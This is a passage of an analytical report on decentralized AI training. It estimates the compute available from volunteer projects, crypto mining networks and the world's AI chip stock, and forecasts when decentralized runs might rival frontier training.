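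A longer run needs fewer machines. Over 200 days, the number of H100s halves, and the number of always-on gaming cards falls from 1.9 million to about 800,000. The gaming-card count falls further because a smaller pool holds fewer copies of the model and so loses less to drift.

Covenant-72B was far below all of these numbers. Its participants' servers were equal to about 440 H100s on average, and a 20-site run of 1e26 useful FLOP would need nearly 120 times as much hardware.

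### What volunteers have supplied

People lent their PCs to science long before anyone tried to train a language model on them. SETI@home, which began in 1999, sent batches of recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope to home computers, which searched them for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. It had more than 5 million participants at its peak, according to Gensyn, and shut down in March 2020. BOINC, a platform from 2002, let many other research projects use the same approach.

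Even a very large number of computers can provide little computing power. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that BOINC had over 790,000 active computers in March 2020, with a combined speed of 41.5 petaFLOPS (4.15e16 FLOP/s), or about 53 billion FLOP/s per computer. On paper, 42 H100s would match the whole platform, and so would the hundred or so machines in the Pluralis run. The comparison is a little unfair to BOINC, because scientific programs often need slower, more precise arithmetic than AI training does.

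Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move and fold, came much closer to the scale of a large training run. Before the pandemic it had 30,000 volunteers and roughly 100 petaFLOPS, according to Guru3D's *Folding@home Passes 1.5 ExaFLOPS in compute performance*. On March 15, 2020, it appealed for help in studying the coronavirus. Ten days later it had passed an exaFLOPS (1e18 FLOP/s), according to Merritt's *Virus War Goes Viral*. In April it reached 2.43 exaFLOPS, with over 700,000 volunteers. Folding@home's *2020 in review and happy new year 2021* lists more than 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores at the peak.

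The project grew about 24-fold in a month without paying anyone. It grew because the pandemic affected everybody, and many people were stuck at home and wanted to do something useful. An AI company would find that hard to reproduce. A 100-day training run would also need its machines for the whole 100 days, and participation in the project fell far below its peak after the first months of the pandemic.

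The organizers also struggled to use the computing power people donated. IPS News reports that the project ran out of simulations to hand out and that incoming results overloaded its servers.

### From Folding@home's peak to a training run

Epoch AI uses Folding@home's record to estimate the largest run that volunteers could support:

2.43e18 FLOP/s × 8.64e6 seconds ≈ 2.1e25 FLOP.

That is about a fifth of 1e26 FLOP, 44 times Covenant-72B's training compute, and about the size of the runs that produced GPT-4 and Llama 3.

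The calculation generously assumes that the network could sustain 2.43e18 FLOP per second on training. In March 2020, the project's total included every device that had returned any work in the previous 50 days (Shilov, 2020, *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*). If the April figure used the same rule, it included devices whose owners had already left and PCs that ran for only an hour a day. Devices would also spend some of the training time waiting. At 20% utilization, the total would fall from 2.1e25 FLOP to about 4e24, even with no learning loss.

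On the other hand, graphics cards have become much faster since 2020. Guru3D equated 1.5 exaFLOPS with 112,000 RTX 2080 Ti cards, or about 1.3e13 FLOP/s each. That is the card's speed in 32-bit arithmetic. An RTX 5090 is about 15 times as fast in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training. Suppose that 280,000 people lent an RTX 5090 today and left it on for 100 days. With the model in 127 slices, there would be about 2,200 copies of each, and Epoch AI's formula would give a learning efficiency of 22%. The result is

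280,000 × 2e14 × 0.20 × 0.22 × 8.64e6 ≈ 2.1e25 useful FLOP,

the same as Epoch AI's estimate. The match is a coincidence, but it makes 2e25 a sensible ceiling for a volunteer swarm that repeats Folding@home's success with modern cards. It may even be too high, since most of the people who answered the appeal in 2020 did not own the most expensive card on the market.

Gensyn doesn't expect unpaid volunteers to provide much more computing power than they already have. It points out that GPT-4's training cluster had a peak of 6.28 exaFLOPS and Llama 3 405B's had 15.8, both well above Folding@home's record. It argues that volunteer projects stay small because the contributors bear all the costs. Gensyn has an interest in this conclusion because it is building a network that pays contributors, but the history of volunteer projects since 1999 supports it.

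### Why folding proteins is easier than training

Folding@home's machines never had to communicate with one another. Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) quotes a message from the project saying that supercomputers use thousands of graphics cards at once on short calculations, while Folding@home splits longer calculations into small pieces and spreads them around the world. If a volunteer switches off a PC halfway through a piece, the server can give the same piece to someone else without disrupting the other volunteers' work.

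Each training update starts from the result of the previous one. Diskin and colleagues write that training a single model takes far more communication than ordinary volunteer projects and offers no natural way to restart a failed job. Volunteers had already trained neural networks in the MLC@Home project, but these were many small, separate models, so the machines had nothing to exchange.

When many participants train together, at least one of them usually fails. In experiments with several hundred active volunteers, Diskin and colleagues found that somebody had network trouble during most training updates. If each participant has a 1% chance of failing during an exchange, the chance that nobody fails is about 5% with 300 participants (0.99^300), compared with 85% in a group of 16.

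Diskin and colleagues therefore had the machines average in small groups and then regroup. If no machine fails, groups of 16 can give 256 machines the exact average in two rounds, because each machine enters the second round with the average of its first group. About 2 million machines would need six rounds. A failure spoils the result for only one group. This method requires extra communication, since every machine has to send its update once per round.

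The software worked, but only 40 volunteers helped train the language model. Folding@home had recently had more than 700,000 participants.

Some volunteer projects resemble part of AI training. From 2017 to 2021, volunteers helped train Leela Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, by running more than 10 million games of the program against itself on their machines. The games were independent of each other, like the attempts that scattered nodes generate in reinforcement learning. But Leela Zero's network was tiny, so the volunteers didn't face the memory problems that a large language model would cause.

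### Checking a claim about US home PCs

According to a claim from June 2026, a quarter of the home PCs in the US would supply 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOPS and match more than a million H100s. The two numbers can be compared by writing both as FLOP/s:

1. An exaFLOPS is 1e18 FLOP/s, so the PCs would supply 1.25e18 to 2.5e18.
2. An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP/s, so a million of them peak at 1e21, which is 1,000 exaFLOPS. Gensyn's figure of 99 exaFLOPS for a cluster of 100,000 H100s agrees.
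3. Dividing 1.25e18 to 2.5e18 by 1e15 gives 1,250 to 2,500 H100s.

The comparison is therefore wrong by a factor of at least 400 to 800.

It is less obvious which of the two numbers is wrong. If the US has about 100 million home PCs, getting 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOPS from a quarter of them (25 million) would take 50 to 100 billion FLOP/s each. BOINC's average was 53 billion, so this is plausible for PCs that compute mostly on their CPUs. To match a million H100s, each PC would need 40 trillion FLOP/s, which takes a gaming card about a fifth as fast as an RTX 5090. Many home PCs have a card that fast, but most don't.

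The total of 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOPS is therefore reasonable for typical PCs, but the comparison with a million H100s is not. Even at the higher total, with 20% utilization and no learning loss, 25 million households would supply only 4.3e24 FLOP in 100 days, about 1/23 of 1e26 FLOP.

### What Bitcoin miners built

Cryptocurrency networks pay people to run computers, and they have grown much larger than any volunteer project. Bitcoin's machines, called miners, compete to find a number that gives a rare result when put through a fixed scrambling function, called a hash. The owner of the winning machine receives new coins. The network's speed is measured in hashes per second, which can't be converted into FLOP/s because hashing uses no floating-point arithmetic.

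Epoch AI therefore compared the two in dollars. It took its prices from IREN, a mining company, which assumed in November 2024 that a machine costs $18.90 for each terahash (a trillion hashes) per second.

1. An exahash is a million terahashes, so machines that compute one exahash per second cost $18.9 million.
2. They use 15 joules per terahash, or 15 megawatts in total. Buildings and power equipment at $750,000 per megawatt add about $11.3 million.
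3. The sum is about $30 million per exahash per second.
4. The whole network ran at 943 exahashes per second, which gives about $28 billion. Epoch AI rounds this to $30 billion.

Epoch AI equates that sum with the price of a 1-gigawatt AI site, which could do a training run of 3e27 FLOP, 30 times the requirement used here. The FLOP figure is about right. At 490 GB200 chips per megawatt of equipment, a gigawatt would power 490,000 chips, which could do 3.2e27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. The price is somewhat optimistic, since Epoch AI later estimated that a gigawatt site would cost $44 billion.

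Bitcoin's machines can only hash, so they couldn't be used for training. The 3e27 estimate shows how much equipment people have bought when a decentralized network paid them for it, and they bought it over many years, not for a single run. The estimate also assumes that the whole sum goes into one efficient site. If the same chips were spread over 10,000 nodes, Epoch AI's sixfold penalty would cut the run to about 5e26 useful FLOP.

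### Ethereum, the closer case

Until September 2022, miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly used graphics cards, which can also train AI models. Shortly before the end, the network computed about 900 terahashes per second. An RTX 3070, a mid-range gaming card from 2020, managed about 60 million hashes per second, so the network was equal to roughly

900e12 ÷ 60e6 = 15 million RTX 3070s.

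An RTX 3070 peaks at about 4e13 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 15 million of them would have a combined peak of 6e20 FLOP/s, the same as 600,000 H100s. At 20% utilization and about 10% learning efficiency, they would do just over 1e26 useful FLOP in 100 days. This estimate is rough because the real network mixed many kinds of card with some specialized machines.

A paid network of gaming cards has already reached about the necessary size once, but those cards would have been poorly suited to training. An RTX 3070 has 8 gigabytes of memory, while a single layer of the trillion-parameter model described earlier needs 31 gigabytes. A training network would also have had to replace almost all the equipment around the cards. Mining doesn't need fast connections to each card or much ordinary memory, so miners often put six or more cards on one cheap computer that had neither. Hundreds of cards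 could share an ordinary home internet line.

In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system in which people secure the network by depositing coins instead of computing, and income from mining it stopped immediately. Some miners moved to smaller currencies, but those paid far too little to support so many graphics cards. Others switched their machines off or sold the cards second-hand, mostly for use in gaming PCs. A few companies started renting out computing power. CoreWeave, one of the largest operators of AI clusters, began as an Ethereum miner, but it reached that size by buying datacenter chips and running them in datacenters, not by pooling its old gaming cards over the internet.

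### Why mining paid

Cryptocurrency mining made it easy to earn money from a spare graphics card. The work needed almost no bandwidth, and a miner could stop at any moment without harming anyone else. The network could pay strangers without trusting them because anyone could check a result far faster than a miner could find it, whereas training updates are much harder to check.

The size of a mining network depends on how much it pays. Ethereum issued about 13,000 coins a day to miners, worth around $21 million at the September 2022 price of roughly $1,600. That comes to about $1.40 a day for each RTX 3070, well above the cost of electricity in most places. When the coin's price rose, people bought more cards. Each new card reduced everyone else's share, so the network grew only until mining was barely profitable.

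A training network can use the same mechanism, and Bittensor already does. Renting 1.9 million RTX 5090s at the minimum price of 13.8 cents an hour would cost a network about $6.4 million a day, less than a third of what Ethereum paid. Covenant-72B's machines would have cost around $17,000 a day to rent. Payments would therefore have to grow about 370-fold, a large increase but one that cryptocurrencies have achieved before.

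It is harder to give people a lasting reason to buy the coins. Ethereum's buyers wanted coins to use the network's financial services or to speculate on the price, and they did not care whether the miners' calculations were useful. A training network could attract speculators too, at least for a while. Unlike mining, it also produces something valuable, so the coins could carry a share of the income from a model. But if anyone can download the finished model, as with Covenant-72B, other companies can offer it to customers without paying the network. Pluralis tries to avoid this by never giving contributors the complete model. That might work, but the network would then have to sell access in competition with the leading laboratories and free open models.

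A decentralized project would have to outbid frontier AI laboratories for machines. Mining companies own sites with large power connections, which are what AI developers want most, and they can choose the better offer. The mining company IREN, whose prices Epoch AI used to value the Bitcoin network, now builds AI clusters for Microsoft.

### How many AI chips exist

The number of datacenter chips is growing so fast that estimates go out of date within months. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

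The current stock of AI chips has to be extrapolated from earlier data. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, which was 65.5% of the largest suppliers' total of about 4.5 million. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, which is about 26% per quarter. At that pace, suppliers would have sold another 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Adding both amounts to the 16 million sold by September 2025 gives a stock of about 42 million. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold, and applying that to the same 16 million also gives about 42 million. Both methods rely on Epoch AI's sales data, so they are not independent.

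If chips took three months to install, about 33 million H100-equivalents were running in autumn 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large sites have 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a total of 44 million in July. But some of those sites were still under construction, so that total probably includes chips that were not yet running.

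A 20-site run of 1e26 FLOP would need 52,000 H100s, or 0.16% of this stock of 33 million. A run of 1e27 FLOP would need ten times as many chips, or 1.6% of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which is enough for the smaller run every two and a half days.

### Chips that the leading laboratories don't use

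Optimists can point out that most of these chips belong to neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together the five labs used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips in operation if 16 million were running and about half if 12 million were. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for other things.

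That left between 6 million and 10 million H100-equivalents outside the five laboratories. Few of them were idle, so most were as unavailable to a decentralized project as the chips the laboratories used. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google rents out about half of its capacity through its cloud business. Other companies train smaller language models, serve open ones to customers, generate images and video, or use AI in biology and robotics.

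Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that a significant fraction of the world's AI compute could be idle for long periods, but it gave no measurement. The fraction seems to be small in 2026, because owners don't leave many chips idle when customers are competing for them. By May, the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% in the year. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 datacenter, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

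Small surpluses still exist, and a run of 1e26 FLOP needs only a small one. Some startups have rented more chips than they can use, and chips that serve customers are often less busy at night. If 1% of the running stock were free at any moment, that would be 330,000 H100-equivalents, six times what the run needs. But different chips would be free every few hours. A site that joined during a three-hour lull would need 27 minutes to download a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter over a 10-gigabit line, and its chips would have to hold a full replica. An owner with enough chips to do this could also sell the time to someone else, often with less trouble.

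Concentrated ownership also limits how much compute a project could gather. The five largest cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A project that can't get chips from any of them, even through a company that rents from them, would be limited to the remaining 29%, about 6 million H100-equivalents. The chips are also concentrated in the US, which has received 72% of the compute delivered since 2022, while about 10% has gone to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A project trying to stay out of reach of US law would have far fewer chips to choose from.

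The leading laboratories are taking a growing share of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18% of the 16 million running. Epoch AI expects each company's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026. If it does, and about 42 million H100-equivalents are running at the end of the year, the two companies' share will be 28%. The rest, which a decentralized project could draw on, would still more than double, from about 13 million H100-equivalents to 30 million.

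### One large gift

An open project can also get computing power from a single donor. Marin, a language model project that began at Stanford University in 2024, lets anyone follow its training runs live and read its code, data recipe and records of failed experiments. It trained its earlier models on chips donated by Google. In September 2026, it started a much larger run on graphics chips donated by the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Open Athena is the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers.

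The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion on each token. With 18 trillion training tokens, the compute is

6 × 23e9 × 18e12 ≈ 2.5e24 FLOP,

about five times Covenant-72B's. Using all 535 billion parameters in the formula would give 5.8e25, which is a mistake to watch for in claims about models of this kind.

Open Athena planned to finish pretraining on December 1, about 90 days after the announcement. That requires an average of 3.2e17 FLOP/s, which about 800 H100s would deliver at 40% utilization, or 1,300 at 25%. At $2.95 an hour each, renting 800 H100s for 90 days costs about $5 million. Covenant-72B's participants had chips equivalent to about 440 H100s for 81 days. Marin therefore got five times as much training compute as Covenant-72B from perhaps two or three times as much hardware, because it used the hardware more efficiently.

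Marin is open but not decentralized in the sense used here, because one donor supplied the chips and one team controls the training. For a group that mainly wants an open model, a gift like this is much simpler than recruiting many contributors, but it makes the project entirely dependent on the donor. A run of 1e26 FLOP would take 40 gifts of this size, or one worth about $200 million.

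## When, if ever, decentralized runs would catch up

Decentralized runs will probably not match the leading laboratories' largest runs this decade. At their recent pace they could reach 1e26 FLOP between 2030 and 2032, and a single rich backer could bring that forward by years. Most of the more optimistic forecasts extrapolate 20-fold annual growth, but decentralized runs grew far more slowly than that in 2026.

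### How to calculate a catch-up date

If decentralized runs grow tenfold a year and frontier runs fivefold, the gap between them halves every year. In general, the time until it closes is

**years = log(gap) ÷ log(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)**

In December 2025, Epoch AI put growth since 2020 at about 20 times a year for decentralized runs, and recent growth at 5 times a year for frontier runs. The gap was therefore shrinking fourfold a year. For a gap of 1,000, the formula gives

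log(1,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) = 3 ÷ 0.602 ≈ 5.0 years.

Epoch AI itself estimates that decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, or by mid-2031, which fits a roughly 2,000-fold gap in training compute. The difference is within the uncertainty of its inputs. Its range for the largest decentralized runs, 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, implies 4.9 to 6.5 years.

The table restarts the projection in December 2026, with decentralized runs a factor of about 200 below the 1e26 line and about 2,000 below the largest runs. It assumes the frontier still grows fivefold a year.

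| Decentralized growth per year | Gap of 200 | Gap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 3.8 years (late 2030) | 5.5 years (mid-2032) |
| 10 times | 7.6 years (mid-2034) | 11 years (late 2037) |
| 5 times | never | never |

In the last row both sides grow at the same rate, so the gap stays the same. The wait depends much more on the growth rate than on the gap. Halving the growth rate from 20 to 10 doubles the wait, while a gap ten times larger lengthens it by less than half.

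The longer waits in the table are not serious predictions, because growth in frontier training compute will slow long before those waits are over. After 11 years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would take about 5e34 FLOP. Doing that in 100 days at 40% utilization would require more than ten trillion H100s.

Growth in frontier training compute may soon slow because runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lasted about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around 2027, give or take two years. If developers didn't compensate with more chips, frontier compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. At that rate, decentralized runs would close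 a 2,000-fold gap in 4.4 years if their compute grew 20-fold a year, and in 23 years if it grew fivefold.

### A target that may not move as fast

The 200-fold gap is measured against the smallest run that reaches top capability, and the compute used in that run may not grow fivefold a year. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 1e26 FLOP on any single run. That would require steadily better training methods, which a decentralized project would also have to adopt. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a project that learned none of the new methods would have to roughly triple its compute each year to keep matching the best models.

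| Decentralized growth per year | Target stays at 1e26 FLOP | Target triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | 2.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 times | 3.3 years | 10.4 years |

At fivefold growth, access to the laboratories' methods makes a seven-year difference. Even the third column is too optimistic for a project without those methods, which would start with a gap of more than 200.

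### What happened to the trend in 2026

Multiplying Epoch AI's range for 2025 by twenty gives 1.2e24 to 1.2e25 FLOP. The upper end is the better test because the trend concerns the largest run. On that basis, somebody should have finished a decentralized run of around 1e25 FLOP by December 2026. The largest known decentralized run is still Covenant-72B, at 4.8e23 FLOP, which is about a twentieth of the prediction and less than half of the lower end. Marin's run on donated chips, which doesn't count because it has a single owner, is only about a fifth of the upper figure.

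Covenant-72B is also older than its publication date suggests. Templar's *checkpoint one* puts the launch on September 12, 2025, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) dates the announcement to March 10, 2026. The published settings imply about 81 days of continuous training, so much of the training may have taken place in 2025. No project seems to have both started and finished a new record run in 2026.

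INTELLECT-1, released in December 2024, used 6e22 FLOP of training compute. Covenant-72B used eight times as much 15 months later, which is growth of about 5.3 times a year. Including the nine months since then, which brought no new record, lowers the average to 2.8 times a year. If the target stayed at 1e26 FLOP, decentralized runs would reach it in early 2030 at the faster rate, or early 2032 at the slower one. If the frontier instead grew fivefold a year, they would need more than a century to close a 2,000-fold gap at the faster rate, while at the slower rate they would never close it.

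Frontier growth may have slowed too. Estimated training compute only doubled between Grok 4 in mid-2025 and the largest runs of 2026, from 5e26 to about 1e27 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would have raised it more than sixfold. The estimates are too rough to establish a slowdown, but forecasts that assume either fast or slow frontier growth are defensible at the moment.

One year is a short time over which to judge the trend, and a single large run could bring decentralized training back to it. By December 2027, however, such a run would need about 2.4e26 FLOP, more than Anthropic used for most of the models it released in 2026.

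### Records that measure something else

Parameter counts kept rising while compute did not. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents a 2026 run by the startup Macrocosmos as the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. The model had 100 billion parameters in a 16-stage pipeline with three copies of each stage, on 48 A100 chips in five US datacenters. But it saw only 1.1 billion tokens, so the compute was

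6 × 100e9 × 1.1e9 = 6.6e20 FLOP,

about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's. Cruz calls it a demonstration that the system works, which is fair. Chips were 30.8% utilized during training, and the system trained about 65% as fast as chips in one datacenter would have. At that pace, and with the pauses for synchronization, the 48 chips would need nearly nine years to process 2 trillion tokens, the usual 20 per parameter.

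Announced runs are even weaker evidence. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the Bittensor network in spring 2026 and called its decentralization "theatre", according to BlockEden.xyz. A developer known as Const started a successor project, Teutonic. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live const is cooking* quotes Const's promise to do in a month what had taken the earlier team a year by training a 30-billion-parameter model, and then to train one with a trillion parameters. Teutonic launched on April 13 with a 0.9-billion-parameter model. By August it had released a 10-billion-parameter model, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

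Teutonic also works differently from the other projects. Participants train rival models, validators compare them on 10,000 samples of text, and the model with the lowest prediction error earns its owner all the rewards until someone beats it. Progress accumulates because each winner can build on the last, but the losers' computing is largely wasted, so a hundred participants don't produce a run a hundred times larger.

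A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2e26 FLOP if it used every parameter on each token. A mixture-of-experts model, or one whose training stopped after a billion tokens as Orion-100B's did, could have as many parameters but take a tiny fraction of the compute.

### Why growth from a small base slows

Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in decentralized training projects grew 600,000-fold after 2020. Dividing its 2025 range by that factor gives a starting point between 1e17 and 1e18 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilization could perform in 4 to 42 minutes. From that level, a project could grow 20-fold by borrowing a few more machines or running overnight.

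Another 20-fold step is much harder from Covenant-72B's size. The table shows what each further step would take if the run's length and efficiency stayed the same.

| | Training compute | H100-equivalents | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8e23 FLOP | 440 | $1.4 million |
| One step | 9.6e24 FLOP | 8,800 | $28 million |
| Two steps | 1.9e26 FLOP | 176,000 | $560 million |
| Three steps | 3.8e27 FLOP | 3.5 million | $11 billion |
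| Four steps | 7.7e28 FLOP | 70 million | $220 billion |

A well-funded startup could afford the first step. Only large companies, governments and perhaps a very successful cryptocurrency could pay for the second. The fourth would take twice as many AI chips as were running worldwide in autumn 2026. Cheaper hardware helps little. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar improves by about 1.35 times a year, so 20-fold annual growth still means raising the budget nearly 15-fold every year.

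New kinds of training pool go through the same early phase of fast growth. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026) joined three public supercomputers, LUMI, Frontier and Snellius, to train one model with 0.6 billion parameters. The paper argues that a single facility grants researchers too little time to train a language model, so they have to combine allocations with different hardware, queues and expiry dates. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 0.6-billion-parameter model would take about 4e19 FLOP to train, or roughly 1/11,000 of Covenant-72B's compute. Training runs on public supercomputers could therefore grow a thousandfold without setting a compute record.

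### What a ceiling does to the curve

Decentralized runs will stop growing once they reach the limit of available compute. Based on the size of Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI estimates that they could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than in 2025, and concludes that the fast growth could last another 3 to 6 years. These estimates are inconsistent. At the past growth rate of 20 times a year, 50-fold growth takes 1.3 years and 5,000-fold growth takes 2.8. Reaching those limits takes 3 to 6 years only at 4 times a year, which is how fast the gap with frontier runs was shrinking. If the limits are right, growth at 20 times a year would end between spring 2027 and autumn 2028, well before the catch-up date of mid-2031.

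Suppose that 20-fold annual growth resumed in December 2026 and continued until a paid network had spent as much on equipment as Bitcoin's miners, enough for about 5e26 useful FLOP on scattered machines. The network would reach that level in 2.3 years, in spring 2029. By then, a frontier growing fivefold a year would have reached about 4e28 FLOP, so the decentralized run would still be about 80 times smaller. The gap would then widen again. Unpaid volunteers would reach their ceiling of about 2e25 FLOP in early 2028.

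These ceilings are imprecise, and they rise as hardware improves. But a project would need a pool far larger than any of them to catch up with a frontier that kept growing at its old rate.

Large companies can use most of the same techniques. Epoch AI expects a very large run across several sites to use much of its compute to generate synthetic data and attempts for reinforcement learning, because that work is easy to split up. A better method that lets scattered startups train three times as much may let a company with ten linked sites do so too.

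### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest | Assumption it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | Technically feasible, but not this decade | Research group without a network of its own | Decentralized projects can't gather enough chips |
| Long | July 2024 | Could produce the best models of all | Founder of Pluralis | Payments attract a pool larger than any company's |
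| Gensyn | Undated, apparently 2024 | Further progress is a reasonable bet | Building a paid network | Idle consumer devices become usable for training |
| Brukhman, in Fair Observer | July 2026 | A matter of when | CoinFund invests in such companies | The growth of 2020–2025 continues |
| Clark | January 2026 | Probably won't match the frontier | Co-founder of Anthropic | The leading laboratories keep their lead in chips |
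| Erdil, in Transformer | March 2025 | Almost impossible on ordinary computers | Then a researcher at Epoch AI | The internet stays too slow and unreliable |
| Heim and Pilz, in Transformer | March 2025 | Fears about policy are overstated | Researchers on computing and governance | A few companies keep owning the large datacenters |

Long argues that decentralized training faces no core technical barrier and that paid networks have already gathered far more computing than any company. The comparison is based on electricity use. In 2022 the Bitcoin network used about 150 terawatt-hours, an average of 17 gigawatts. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would draw 240 megawatts, about one-seventieth as much.

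That advantage has mostly gone. If OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, the company will end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents. Even if they were all as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, they would draw about 5.7 gigawatts, a third of what Bitcoin drew in 2022. A paid network might still become larger than any laboratory's fleet, but it would now have to outgrow Bitcoin to be much larger.

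Gensyn's piece is more cautious than its title suggests. Gensyn acknowledged that decentralized methods had mostly topped out at 1 to 2 billion parameters, and that further progress would require more breakthroughs or a shift to small, modular models that run on people's own devices. Decentralized models have since grown much larger. But Gensyn expected frontier runs to reach about 2e29 FLOP by 2030. To match that by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest decentralized runs would have to grow about 25-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, faster than it grew when a single graphics card could set a record.

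Brukhman describes decentralized training as a third competitor in the race between the US and China, and says it is closing the gap faster than either. His claim rests on Epoch AI's growth rates, which stopped holding for decentralized runs at about the time he wrote. He also describes Pluralis as training its model across thousands of GPUs, but the run had 330 contributor nodes in total and about 60 at a time. He is partly right that critics keep retreating to new objections, since they said training over the internet couldn't work and it does. But critics have raised the size of the pool as an objection all along, and nobody has answered it with a run.

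Cruz goes further than most and argues that training over the internet could become cheaper than in a datacenter. One of his arguments is that hosting a full copy of the Orion model costs about $20 an hour, while a Covenant participant's server costs about $50. But the server is 3.6 times as fast at peak, so Orion's chips cost about 44% more for the same arithmetic. His stronger argument is that a contributor can join with a single chip for $1.25 an hour.

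Erdil's scepticism holds up for home computers that would have to exchange a whole model, but it is less convincing for pipelines. Erdil allowed that training across several small datacenters might be possible, and called the effect of reinforcement learning highly uncertain. Heim and Pilz argued instead that only around a dozen companies own datacenters with enough computing power for a frontier model, even when a run can use several sites. Large improvements in network technology would not necessarily change that.

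*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that very large distributed runs look feasible at a multiple of the cost of centralized ones.

Clark has the best public record of short-range forecasts. In April 2025, Clark predicted a distributed run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant-72B was under way by then but came out about three months late. Clark's earlier prediction of a 30-billion-parameter run by April 2025 came true only if INTELLECT-2 counts, and that run did not pretrain its model. Both forecasts were about parameter count, whose trend has held up better than that of compute. In *Import AI 439*, Clark (2026) said decentralized compute would "probably not" ever rival the frontier, but expected much larger runs by a wider group of developers.

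### What the companies are doing

The startups that set the early records have mostly stopped trying to make the next run as large as possible. Prime Intellect raised $130 million in July 2026. Its announcement, *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, argues that pretraining concentrated frontier AI in a few laboratories and that reinforcement learning opens it up again. According to the version published by Intel Capital, an investor, the company plans "ever-larger compute clusters" and larger reinforcement learning runs, and has more than $100 million in annualized revenue from customers who use its tools. That version doesn't mention decentralized pretraining.

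At late-2026 prices, Prime Intellect's whole $130 million would pay for about 3.5e25 useful FLOP on H100s rented at 20 sites, about 70 times the record for a decentralized run. The company evidently prefers to spend the money on other things, which is understandable because it has paying customers.

Nous Research made a similar change after Consilience. Its undated announcement, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, describes a move "from provability to performance" in which its network would train several models in parallel, test different data mixtures, and fine-tune an existing 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. These are sensible ways to get better models from a small pool of compute, but they divide the pool, so the largest single run gets smaller.

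Pluralis still has the original ambition of training a frontier model over the internet on thousands of consumer devices, with anyone free to join. Avraham and colleagues open their 2026 report by asking whether this is possible. Their run used about 1/38,000 of the compute of the largest runs of 2026.

The record could still jump without a trend leading up to it. Very few projects attempt large decentralized runs, so the growth rate depends on a few decisions. A government or billionaire who spent $370 million on H100s at 20 sites could complete a run of 1e26 useful FLOP within a year or so, if the software worked at that scale. But they would need a reason to do this instead of renting one large cluster for less.

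### Disagreements about facts and about success

Experiments or financial accounts could settle several of these disputes. Long and Epoch AI disagree about how many suitable chips a network could attract by paying for them. Nobody knows how well thousands of replicas learn together, but a test with a few hundred would narrow the range of estimates considerably. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that industry projects don't typically report their total costs, and that there are no clear measurements of how costs change with model size and distance. It suggests comparing the full dollar costs of centralized and decentralized runs from start to finish. One complete set of accounts would be more useful for forecasting than another record parameter count.

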